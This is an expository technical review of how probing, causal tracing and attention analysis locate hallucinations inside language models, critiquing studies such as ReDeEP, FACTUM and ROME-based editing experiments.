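When a question has no accompanying text, attention can still show how much weight the model gave to the words that determine the answer. *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) calls these words *constraints*. In "Tell me the year the basketball player Michael Jordan was born in", the constraint is the player's name. The researchers asked three Llama-2 models more than 40,000 questions and recorded attention from the last token of the prompt to the constraint.

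Answers tended to be more accurate when attention to the constraint was higher. SAT Probe, a logistic regression on the attention weights, predicted correctness about as well as the model's probability for its answer, though often slightly worse. Combining the two usually worked best. For the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, attention weights from the first half of the layers were enough to predict correctness on most datasets, so signs of failure were present well before the output.

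The probe can also show which part of a question the answer is likely to get wrong. When a user requests a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939, it gives separate probabilities that the author and the date are right. If these are 0.9 and 0.4, it multiplies them to get 0.36 for the whole answer and marks the date as the likely problem, whereas the answer's overall probability alone wouldn't show which part is the problem.

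It is less clear why the weights predict errors. They also correlated with how well known a player was (rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three models), and models tend to be more accurate about famous people. Ferrando and colleagues found that heads attend less to unfamiliar names, so low attention to a name may mostly reflect the model's unfamiliarity with it. That would also explain why attention to the subject detected unassociated hallucinations much better than associated ones in Cheang and colleagues' tests. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found wrong answers in which the model had attended to the constraint.

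Graph measures have also done well on factual errors, although they discard most of the information about location. In *HalluZig*, Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026) average the attention weights over each layer's heads and keep the strongest as links between tokens. They then record the layers at which each closed loop of links appears and disappears. They expect loops in false text to last for fewer layers. On encyclopaedia-style passages that people had checked for errors, a classifier using these records reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.83 with three models. An earlier attention score reached 0.68 to 0.72, but it was not trained on labelled examples, so the comparison is uneven. Using only the first 70% of the layers gave nearly the same result as using all of them.

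The labels belong to fixed passages, so the three models were processing the errors rather than generating them. As with hidden states, an attention pattern that appears after a false word may result from that word.

### Copying from the text and adding stored knowledge

A contextual hallucination could arise because the model took too little information from the text or because its stored knowledge overrode that information. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to measure these causes separately in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used replies based on accurate retrieved documents, including replies in which the model misreported those documents.

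The *external context score* of an attention head is the cosine similarity between the current token's final-layer state and the average final-layer state of the 10% of context tokens to which the head gives the most weight. The score is high if the head attended to text that resembles what the model is writing. The *parametric knowledge score* of an MLP measures how much the predicted probabilities change between logit lens readings taken just before and just after the MLP.

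The context score was higher for truthful replies than for hallucinated ones in 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. The heads whose scores were most closely tied to errors were often *copying heads*, whose weight matrices tend to reproduce the attended token in the output. In late layers, the MLP score was higher for hallucinated replies. The researchers conclude that late MLPs add too much stored knowledge, while the information that copying heads retrieve is lost. Further analysis indicated that the model more often lost information after attending to it than failed to attend to it. If so, a plain map of attention weights would look normal for most of these errors.

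The count of 1,006 heads is weaker evidence than it appears, because every head's score compares the context with the same final state of the current token. If a false word's final state is unlike the document in general, nearly every head will score lower, regardless of what it did. The MLP score is also ambiguous, because it ignores the direction of the change. An MLP that raises the correct word's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 scores the same as one that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5.

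To test for causes, Sun and colleagues added noise to the copying heads' attention scores and amplified the late MLPs. Both changes reduced the probability of truthful replies more than the same changes to other heads and MLPs did. This shows that the selected parts matter for truthful replies, but not that the same changes occur when the model hallucinates on its own.

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, January 2026), a study of false citations, found a nearly opposite pattern in the MLPs. Two Llama models, with three billion and eight billion parameters, wrote reports from up to 15 documents, with a source number after each statement. A citation counted as false if the numbered document didn't support the statement, even when the statement was true. *FACTUM* then examined the models' states at the source number, for 208 correct and 93 false citations from the smaller model and 465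 correct and 107 false ones from the larger.

In both models, MLPs changed the hidden state more at correct citations than at incorrect ones. Dassen and colleagues argue that stored knowledge helps to confirm the document's content, so strong MLP activity isn't a fault in itself. Similarity to the attended text was higher for correct citations in the smaller model but followed no consistent pattern in the larger one.

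| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Four attention and MLP scores | 0.715 | 0.737 |
| The two *ReDeEP* scores | 0.668 | 0.536 |
| Perplexity | 0.638 | 0.670 |

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. *ReDeEP* measures how much an MLP changes the predicted words, whereas *FACTUM* measures the length of the vector it adds, and a long vector can leave the prediction unchanged. The errors also differ, since choosing the wrong source number is not the same as misreporting a document. Neither measure isolates stored knowledge, because an MLP may also be processing information that attention has just brought from the text, and both scores would count this as knowledge from memory.

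### Why a weight is not an influence

A head multiplies each attention weight by a *value vector*, which it computes from the attended token's hidden state, and adds the product to the current position. The product's effect on the choice between "Seattle" and "Portland" depends on the weight and on the vector's length and direction.

In a simplified example, one attention head acts at the last token of "The Space Needle is in the city of", and each value vector has just two numbers. The first changes the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Portland", and the second raises the logits of all city names equally.

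| Attended token | Weight | Value vector | Product | Length of product | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| city | 0.7 | (0.1, 3.0) | (0.07, 2.10) | 2.10 | 0.07 |
| Needle | 0.2 | (4.0, 0.5) | (0.80, 0.10) | 0.81 | 0.80 |

"City" has more than three times the weight of "Needle" but less than a tenth of its effect on which city the model names. A common correction is to measure the length of the product, but this still ranks "city" first. The product's direction also matters, and researchers can judge it only relative to a particular pair of answers. Even then, the calculation covers only the head's direct effect on the output, and later layers may transform what the head adds.

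The attention measure that best predicts errors is not necessarily the one that best reflects influence on the answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained SAT Probe on attention weights alone and on the lengths of the products of weights and value vectors, and the weights alone predicted errors better. This is possible because a weight can indicate that a name is unfamiliar without affecting the answer.

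*Attention sinks* are an extreme case of high weight with little content. A head's weights must sum to one, even when no token is relevant. In that case, many heads place most of the weight on the first token, often a marker for the start of the text. If that token's value vector has a length of 0.05, a weight of 0.8 adds a vector of length only 0.04.

Sinks can easily distort a lookback ratio. Adding a start marker with a weight of 0.6 to the bakery example shrinks all the other weights to 40% of their former values. If the marker counts as supplied text, the average weight is 0.824/8 = 0.103 for the supplied text and 0.176/4 = 0.044 for the reply. The ratio rises from 0.42 to 0.70, although the head gives the passage less weight than before.

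Dassen and colleagues treat the sink as a useful signal. In both of their models, their measure of attention to the first token was higher for correct citations. They suggest that the sink helps a model combine information over a long text without blurring it. It may also be that more heads have nothing to retrieve when the source is clear. The result fits both explanations. They also used whichever summary of the weights predicted best, such as the average over heads or the trend across layers, so "higher" may not always mean more total attention.

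The dispute over whether attention explains a model's output is older than these detectors. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied smaller, recurrent networks that classified texts or answered questions using a single attention layer. The attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace could also replace the weights with a very different set and leave the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that the original weights therefore could not be the reason for the prediction.

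Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each input, without training a network to produce them. Training a whole network to give the same predictions with different attention proved harder, and how far the weights could differ depended on the dataset. The original weights also helped a simpler network, which processed each word on its own, more than the alternative weights did. On some datasets, however, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so there was little for attention to explain. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one.

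That weaker standard may be enough for someone who wants a plausible account of a prediction, but locating an error requires knowing whether the answer would have changed if a head had attended to other tokens. The problem is worse in a transformer with dozens of layers than in a single-layer network, because the state at each token already mixes information from other tokens.

Attention maps also leave out the MLPs. If an MLP at "Needle" adds the wrong city, a map of the head that copies the city to "of" could look the same as when the MLP adds the right one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say they left MLPs out because MLPs don't move information between tokens. This is a serious gap for factual errors, since causal tracing suggests that MLPs supply much of the information that heads later extract.

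### No single sign of an error

Many proposed explanations of hallucination name one direction of change, such as too little attention to the source. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them, offer a good test because researchers can separate attention to the image from attention to words. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, July 2026) examined LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on two tasks. The models described 500 photographs in the first task. In the second, the researchers supplied both "Yes" and "No" as answers to 9,000 questions about whether an object was present, and recorded the attention for each answer.

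One study divided each head's attention weight among the system instructions, the image, the user's text and the model's own earlier words, then used these shares to build six measures, including the ratio of text to image attention and how evenly a head spreads its weight over the image. No measure changed in a consistent direction during hallucinations across heads, layers, models and tasks. Within one model and task, the same measure could rise in some heads and fall in others. The association between image attention and errors reversed between the two tasks.

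Hallucinated words in LLaVA's image descriptions fell into three groups. In the first, attention heads gave unusually little weight to the image, as the common explanation predicts. In the second, they gave it unusually high weight, and in the third, they gave extra weight to the model's own earlier words.

The pattern across individual heads was far more stable. Wang and colleagues calculated each head's usual division of weight on correct words, which they call its role, and measured how far it departed from this on a given word:

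$$r = \frac{\pi - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\pi$ is the head's current weight on one source, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that weight on correct words. If a head's weight on the image averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a weight of 0.45 has a score of 3. A logistic regression on all heads' scores separated hallucinated from correct words with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99. Averaging the scores within each layer, or shuffling them among heads, made detection clearly worse. A refined version averaged 0.93 across six models and four benchmarks.

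The departures were partly concentrated in a minority of heads. The top 10% of heads, chosen on one half of the data, accounted for 21% to 33% of the total departure in the other half, compared with 10% to 12% expected by chance. Wang and colleagues explicitly decline to name these heads as the source of the errors, because they did not change individual heads. The departures might cause the hallucination, result from it or reflect processing that counteracts it.

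### Changing the heads

Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by intervening on the heads. Blocking attention between chosen tokens, as Geva and colleagues did, tests whether the model relies on information passing directly between them. Replacing a head's whole output also accounts for the value vectors, which an attention map doesn't show.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues did this in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (May 2026) for questions that contradict an image. For example, a question may assume that a picture contains an object that isn't there, and the model often answers as if the object were there. This is a contextual hallucination because the image is part of the input. The correct run uses the same image with a neutral question.

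The researchers first measured how strongly a model favoured the false answer over the true one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log p(\text{false answer}) - \log p(\text{true answer})$$

They then copied one head's output from the neutral run into the misleading run and recorded the fall in $\mathcal{L}$ as the head's score. Suppose the picture shows a cat and the question assumes it shows a dog. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.60 and "cat" 0.20, $\mathcal{L}$ is log 3, or 1.10. If copying one head's output changes these probabilities to 0.50 and 0.30, $\mathcal{L}$ drops to 0.51 and the head scores 0.59. A positive score means the head's output in the misleading run was pushing the model towards the false answer. They call a head with a positive score a *driving head* and one with a negative score a *resisting head*.

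The scores are averages over 256 examples in each of five models with seven to eight billion parameters. The driving and resisting heads were both mostly in the middle and later layers. The driving heads' scores added up to about 1.5 times those of the resisting heads, but resistance was concentrated in fewer heads. The five strongest resisting heads accounted for 27% of all resistance, compared with 14% of all driving effects for the five strongest driving heads.

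A score from replacing one head at a time may not hold when heads interact, so the researchers also set whole groups of heads to zero while the models wrote their answers. On 500 new examples, removing driving heads reduced hallucination in all five models, and removing resisting heads increased it. Removing the same number of random heads changed little, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from weakening attention in general.

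The heads were identified using examples about objects, but removing them also reduced errors about attributes and relations between objects. In LLaVA-NeXT, for example, the hallucination rate fell from 65% to 33% for attributes and from 68% to 48% for relations. Removing the heads also helped on a second benchmark. They therefore seem to contribute to a fairly general tendency to accept what the question assumes.

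This tendency is useful when the question is right. A version called MACI therefore removes the driving heads only when a probe on the resisting heads detects a conflict. The probe's AUROC was 0.89 to 0.95. The table gives hallucination rates on misleading questions about objects, and accuracy on the matching neutral questions.

| Model | Hallucination, unchanged | Driving heads always removed | MACI | Neutral accuracy, unchanged | Neutral accuracy, MACI |
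|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% | 22.5% | 24.1% | 78.2% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% | 25.9% | 26.4% | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% | 22.4% | 26.2% | 71.9% | 70.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% | 42.9% | 46.8% | 73.5% | 68.8% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% | 66.1% | 67.6% | 63.4% | 56.9% |

The study also tested ASCD, a method that selects heads by their attention statistics instead. On Qwen2.5-VL, ASCD left the hallucination rate at 29.1% and lowered neutral accuracy to 63.5%. ASCD also changes the heads in a different way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how they were chosen. The result is still consistent with the other evidence that an unusual attention pattern is a poor guide to which heads to change.

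Even these interventions leave some doubt about what the driving heads do. The neutral question lacks the false assumption, so a head could score highly by carrying the question's words forward, as it would for a true assumption. This may be why InternVL3 and LLaVA lost accuracy, or the probe may have raised false alarms. A better-matched test would compare the misleading question with one that has the same wording but whose assumption is true of the picture. Heads that push towards the question's wording in both cases would be general-purpose, and only those whose effect changed with the picture would be specific to the error.

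## Do probing, causal tracing and attention analysis point to the same place?

If a probe locates errors at layer 15 in one model and patching locates them at layer 30 in another, the difference may come from the methods or from the models. A fair comparison applies at least two methods to the same model and task. Few studies do this, and their results are mixed. Probes and attention measures can both detect errors without pointing to the same location. A probe and a causal map agree much better when researchers trace the probe's own output.

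### Probes and attention on the same answers

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, ran several detectors on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with about 400 answers from each of four datasets. The datasets were TruthfulQA; HaluEval-QA, which supplies a passage of evidence with each question; FEVER, which contains claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes; and a synthetic set of simple facts such as capitals and chemical symbols.

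Aiersilan trained a probe at every layer on the hidden state of the answer's last token. For attention, Aiersilan measured the entropy of that token's attention weights, averaged over each layer's heads, in only the first, middle and last layers. Entropy is high when the weights are spread over many tokens. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the three models, and the best layer for Llama, Mistral and Qwen in that order. Llama and Mistral have 32 layers and Qwen has 28.

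| Dataset | Linear probe | Best layer | Attention entropy | Best of three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 13, 16, 19 | 0.489–0.603 | last, last, middle |
| HaluEval-QA | 0.997–0.998 | 15, 18, 19 | 0.866–0.941 | first, first, first |
| FEVER | 0.921–0.960 | 17, 14, 20 | 0.580–0.686 | middle, middle, last |
| Synthetic | 0.998–1.000 | 32, 18, 17 | 0.639–0.774 | last, middle, last |

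Neither probing nor attention analysis gives a well-supported location for the HaluEval errors. The probing results suggest the middle of the network or somewhat later, while the attention results suggest the first layer.

All the answers came from the datasets, so the models never made these errors themselves. This setup favours probes most clearly over two other methods in the study, which sample the model's own replies and measure how much they vary. Those methods scored only 0.425 to 0.541. Such low scores were almost inevitable, because each question came with one true and one false answer, and both methods score only the question, so the two answers get the same score.

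Attention entropy does depend on the supplied answer, but its comparison with the probes was still unfair. A probe had about 4,000 trained weights and could use any layer, while the attention measure was a single untrained number from one of three layers. Wang and colleagues found that averaging over heads discards much of the information about errors in attention patterns. The gap between 0.9 and 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that attention patterns contain less information.

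The choice of best layer is also uncertain. Aiersilan tested each probe on 20% of the answers, or about 80, and chose the layer with the highest AUROC, averaged over three training runs. He doesn't mention using separate validation answers for this choice. With 80 answers and a true AUROC of 0.91, the standard error is about 0.03, which is larger than many differences between neighbouring layers. For Llama on HaluEval-QA, AUROC stayed at about 0.998 from layer 12 to layer 24. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower AUROC by at most 0.02. The results support a broad band of layers, which in Qwen lies well past the middle.

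A simpler explanation for the perfect scores on the synthetic set may be that some test statements also appeared in training. Aiersilan built the set from 78 facts, but it contains 200 true statements. Unless the wording varied, many of these must be repeats, and some probably ended up in both the training and test data.

### Evidence or answer length?

Aiersilan suggests that first-layer attention works on HaluEval-QA because the weights concentrate on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. This is doubtful because the first layer's input represents each token on its own, so its heads can't compare the meaning of an answer with the meaning of a passage. At most, they could respond to an answer whose last word also appears in the passage.

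The signal could also come from the answer's length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that false answers in HaluEval tend to be longer than correct ones. It also found that the length of models' own answers to other questions detected errors with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.73, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for semantic entropy. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) reports the same bias in a set of 15,443 pairs of answers about financial filings, where hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0.

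Longer text can raise entropy directly. If a head spreads its weight evenly over $n$ tokens, the entropy is $\log_2 n$ bits. With 100 tokens of passage and question, a 3-token answer gives 6.69 bits and a 20-token answer gives 6.91. Aiersilan found a difference in the same direction, with higher entropy for false answers. But 0.22 bits is small compared with the effect of passage length, since increasing the length from 80 tokens to 120 adds 0.58 bits. Total length alone would probably not produce an AUROC of 0.94.

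The last token may matter more. A first-layer head's query, which helps determine where it attends, depends only on the current token's identity and position. An answer written as a full sentence often ends with a full stop, while a short answer may end with a name, and these endings could easily produce different attention patterns. Another of Aiersilan's measurements fits this explanation. It is the distance between the average true and false states at each layer, divided by the spread within each group. On HaluEval-QA, this ratio peaked at layer 0 in Mistral and Qwen, where the last token's state contains no information about the rest of the text. The true and false answers must therefore differ in how they end, although their states overlap heavily at that layer.

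A length-matched test would help settle the matter. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) describes one for other datasets. Once true and false answers were matched by length, a classifier that used only length scored 0.500 to 0.530. Aiersilan reports no such control. The same cues could have helped the probes on HaluEval-QA, so their scores on TruthfulQA and FEVER are more informative than the 0.998.

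### Tracing a probe and an answer together

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared probing with causal tracing more directly, by applying causal tracing to the probe itself. They asked each of eight models (2 to 13 billion parameters) every question 32 times. They trained a probe on the final-layer state at the end of the question to predict the share of answers that were correct. The probe's output therefore estimates how likely the model is to answer correctly.

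For causal tracing, they replaced the layer-0 states of the subject's tokens with zeros and restored one clean state at a time. They measured the effect on both the probability $m$ of the correct answer and the probe's output $p$. If the same states support both, a restored state should win back the same fraction of each:

$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

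Suppose corruption lowers the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.1 and the probe's output from 0.9 to 0.3. If restoring a state at the subject raises the probe's output to 0.6, which recovers half of the drop, the formula predicts an answer probability of 0.45.

The prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in $m$ for most questions. It did significantly better than chance on 403 of the 414 questions tested across the eight models. Both maps showed the familiar early and late sites.

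Agreement was weaker when Teplica and colleagues removed components instead, and the maps were far from interchangeable. When they removed one attention or MLP layer at a time, changes in the probe's output predicted changes in accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but the median share of variation explained was only 33%. In another test, they removed random groups of components and estimated each component's effect by regression. The effects on the probe explained between 6% and 53% of the variation in the effects on accuracy.

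For the question "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the state at "Google" raised the probe's confidence but pushed the probability of the correct answer, also "Google", below its level in the corrupted run. This was common when the answer appeared in the question, perhaps because some attention heads suppress the copying of words from the prompt. Information about confidence and about the answer also often reached the last token in different layers. Restoring a state generally changed the probe's output more than it changed the answer's probability.

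Teplica and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence and its answer come largely from the same parts of the network. Some of this agreement results from the design, however, because the probe and the model's output matrix both read the final-layer state of the last token. Anything that stops information about the subject from reaching that state will affect both. A useful control would be to apply causal tracing to a probe for an unrelated property, such as whether the subject is a person or a company. If the same two sites appeared, they would be a general route for information about the subject, not one specific to confidence.

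The study also leaves out the errors that matter most here, because it excludes questions on which the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.05 or less. On those questions there was almost no probability to restore. One asked which instrument Terence Blanchard plays, and the model was confidently wrong. Teplica and colleagues suggest that in such cases the probe may follow the wrong answer's route through the model. If so, the probe would be measuring how strongly the model recalls something. Cheang and colleagues give the same explanation for why probes miss associated hallucinations.

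### When the right value is present in a wrong run

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* compares the methods on actual errors. In one task, the prompt contains "KEY1 = [apple]" and later "KEY2 = [banana]", with long filler after each. The filler repeats the wrong value 12 times. The model must then report the value of KEY1. The researchers call a wrong reply a *procedural hallucination* because the model only had to copy a value from its prompt. This is a form of contextual hallucination.

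With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly in 20% of trials. The researchers trained probes to predict the correct value, out of about 50 candidates, from the state at the position where the answer begins. On trials where the model had output a wrong candidate, probe accuracy was 2% at layer 0 (chance), 8% at layer 18 and 74% at the final layer. With 512 tokens of filler, the model never answered correctly, but the final-layer probe found the correct value in 39% of such errors.

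The probe result suggests that the model had the right value but failed to pass it to the output. The researchers take this view, and it is broadly reasonable, but the value can't have been lost in a later layer, because the output matrix and the probe both read the same final state. Both are also linear, so the state must favour the wrong word in the directions that the output matrix uses, while encoding the right one in a way that a specially trained probe can detect. For example, one set of directions might encode the value of KEY1 and another the most recently repeated value. The study doesn't report how often the right word came second in the model's own ranking. If it usually did, much of the information had reached the output, and a bias towards recent words was enough to override it.

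To test for causal effects, the researchers built matching prompts with random filler instead of the repeated wrong value. They copied single attention or MLP outputs from these prompts into the runs that gave wrong answers and measured how much of the lost logit difference each restored. The most effective attention layer restored 18% in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 23% in a Llama model and 36% in a Gemma model. This evidence alone suggests that late attention matters but no single layer decides the answer.

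Probing and patching both point to the late layers, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The patching covered only the last eight layers of each model, so it could not have revealed an earlier site. Also, the probe results come from the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, while the patching results come from the instruct version.

The role of the MLPs is also doubtful. The researchers infer that late MLPs corrupt the right pairing, because copying the last MLP's output from a correct run into a wrong one lowered the logit difference by about a fifth of the gap in Qwen and Gemma. But that drop means the MLP's original output favoured the right word more than the copied output did. The MLP may be dampening whichever word is ahead, in which case it was reducing the error in the wrong run.

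Two attention heads in Gemma looked alike under patching but had opposite effects when removed. Patching in either head's output from a correct run helped the right answer. Removing the layer 25 head from the wrong run raised the right answer's logit difference by 0.51, while removing the layer 22 head lowered it by 0.32.

The study didn't examine attention weights. A map of them might have shown heavy weight on the repeated "banana", suggesting that the model attended to the wrong word, or on "apple", suggesting that it processed the prompt correctly. Neither map would show how much the attended word contributed to the output.

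### Judging methods by their explanations

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, tried to rank methods on a common scale. Their own method, DST, applies the logit lens at the answer position and lists the top-ranked words in each layer. For each word, it finds the prompt token whose hidden state most favours that word, replaces the token with an unrelated one, and runs the model again. The resulting drops in probability for the other words become links in a graph. In one prompt, "river" should have settled the meaning of "bank". The graph for a small Qwen model still centred on river words at layer 15 but had shifted to financial words by layer 23, and the model gave the financial meaning. Because DST changes the prompt, its links identify influential prompt tokens but don't show which hidden state would correct the answer if replaced.

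The comparison used four models with up to about a billion parameters and ambiguous prompts such as "I am in a forest. I see a trunk. Is it an automobile part?" The researchers turned each method's output into a short written explanation, and a language model scored how faithfully the explanation described the cause of the answer. The average scores, from 0 to 1, were 0.23 for attention weights, 0.49 for the logit lens, 0.59 for causal tracing and 0.71 for DST. The comparison didn't include a probe trained to detect errors.

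These scores are poor evidence of where hallucinations originate. The judge was given the prompt, the model's answer, the correct answer and the explanation, but nothing from inside the model. Its instructions allotted up to four of ten points to a plausible mechanism, so a convincing but false account could score well. DST's output consists of related words, which are easier to turn into a convincing story than a list of attention weights is. Bhatia and colleagues found that scores from five language models agreed closely, but the models may judge plausibility in the same way, and the human check was small and informal.

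In one published example, a prompt stated that the capital of Chad had just been renamed Canberra and asked whether that was now its name. The model answered "No", and the explanation cited real-world geography. The model's knowledge of geography very likely did cause the mistake, but the judge gave the explanation 2.15 out of 10 because it didn't follow the prompt's premise. A better test would change the token or internal state that an explanation cites and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

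### What each method can support

The table compares the methods in their usual forms.

| | Probing | Causal tracing | Attention analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | From which states can an observer read the error? | Which states change the answer when a researcher replaces them? | To which tokens do the heads give weight? |
| Data needed | Hundreds or thousands of labelled answers | Closely matched runs, one right and one wrong | One answer for a map, many labelled answers for a trained detector |
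| Unit located | A layer and token position, or a direction | A hidden state, module output or head | A head and the tokens it attends to |
| Cost in model runs | One per answer, for all layers together | Two per prompt, plus one for each state and noise sample | One per answer |
| What a positive result supports | The state contains information that predicts errors in similar data | Replacing the state changes the answer on the tested prompts | The head had access to those tokens and weighted them as shown |
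| Commonest false conclusion | The error began where the probe scores highest | The peak is where the model stores the fact or first went wrong | The token with the most weight determined the answer |

These differences lead the methods to disagree in several ways. A probe can read information from a state that has little effect on the answer, as the experiment that removed a probe's features from Gemma showed. A token can also receive a large attention weight but contribute little.

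In other cases, the methods find different points on the same path through the model. For example, a probe may work best at the end of the prompt while causal tracing finds a large effect at the subject. Teplica and colleagues traced the probe's output, which can show whether the two points are connected.

A cause can also be spread over many components. Suppose "Portland" leads "Seattle" by 2.0 logits because eight heads each add 0.4 less to "Seattle" than they should. Repairing one head reduces the lead to 1.6 and leaves the answer wrong, while repairing all eight adds 3.2 to "Seattle" and corrects it. A probe could easily read the combined shortfall from the final hidden state, but patching one head at a time would show only eight small effects. Patching groups of heads would reveal the cause but locate it less precisely.

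Agreement between methods can also be misleading. In Cheang and colleagues' tests, hidden states and attention to the subject gave similar results, probably because both reflected whether the model had recalled anything about the subject.

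## Does knowing where an error arises help to correct it?

Researchers want to locate errors largely because they hope to repair them. Since 2023, however, experiments with causal tracing and probes of truthfulness have mostly gone against the assumption that the best place to change an answer is where the model produces it, though some other ways of choosing a location have done better. If a model puts the Space Needle in Portland because an MLP at "Needle" adds the wrong city, the assumption makes it seem natural to change only that MLP. Researchers often also rely on the assumption when they edit the place a method has found and take a successful edit as evidence that the method found the right place.

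### Writing a fact into an MLP

After their tracing experiments, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes only the second of an MLP's two matrices, $W$, which they treat as a store of keys and values. A key $k$ is the pattern of activations that a subject produces, and its value $Wk$ is the vector that the MLP adds to the hidden state.

Suppose a researcher wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME computes the key $k_*$ by averaging the activations at "Needle" over 50 short texts that end with the name. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it at "Needle", while changing as little as possible how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

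$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$ records how the activations vary together in Wikipedia text. Of all the matrices that return $v_*$ for $k_*$, this one disturbs the values of other keys least. Its effect on any other key $k$ is

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + s\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

For the Space Needle, $s$ is 1 and the MLP outputs $v_*$. If the Colosseum's key gives $s = 0.05$, the MLP's output for the Colosseum changes by only 5% as much.

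To test the edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and questions about similar subjects. The first two columns of results below show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one. The last column shows how often the correct answer was still more probable for similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected.

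| GPT-2 XL | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Meng and colleagues tried ROME, their method for editing facts, at each combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last subject token and carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, close to the early site that causal tracing had found. They took this to confirm that the middle MLPs store facts.

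However, both maps are averages over many facts, so they can peak in the same part of the network even if the tracing result for any one fact doesn't help to predict where an edit will work.

### Tracing and editing the same fact

Hase and colleagues made the comparison fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of these facts, tracing pointed outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. They measured each layer's tracing effect by restoring five neighbouring MLP layers, and then used ROME to insert a false answer at one of nine layers. Their main measure of success was the *rewrite score*, the increase in the false answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible increase:

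$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

If an edit works best where the model stores the fact, the rewrite score should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so facts with a larger tracing effect there were slightly harder to overwrite. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regressions to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could explain.

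| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except layer 28, the last in GPT-J. An edit there is almost bound to fail because it comes too late to reach the end of the prompt. Most of the variation between layers therefore probably comes from this one layer, so the 94.7% figure does not show that the layer must be chosen with care.

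So many edits scored close to perfect that little variation was left for tracing to explain. But tracing explained only 0.1 of the remaining 5.3 percentage points, or about 2%. The finding also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and scores based on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects.

Inserting a false answer may be the wrong kind of edit to compare with causal tracing. Hase and colleagues tried four others: restoring the answer the model gave under noise, erasing the right answer, strengthening it, and *Fact Forcing*, which trains the model to give the right answer even with noise on the subject. Fact Forcing is the most similar to causal tracing, which also starts from a noisy subject and aims for the right answer. Hase and colleagues repeated each task with MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning.

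Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points. Even there, a researcher would do better to ignore the tracing result and always edit an early or middle layer.

### What the result leaves standing

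These experiments show that causal tracing is a poor way to choose which layer to edit for a particular fact, but not that it is wrong about how information moves through the model. Hase and colleagues point out that tracing correctly identified the last subject token as important, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. In their view, tracing finds where a state carries the fact, which need not be where an edit can override it.

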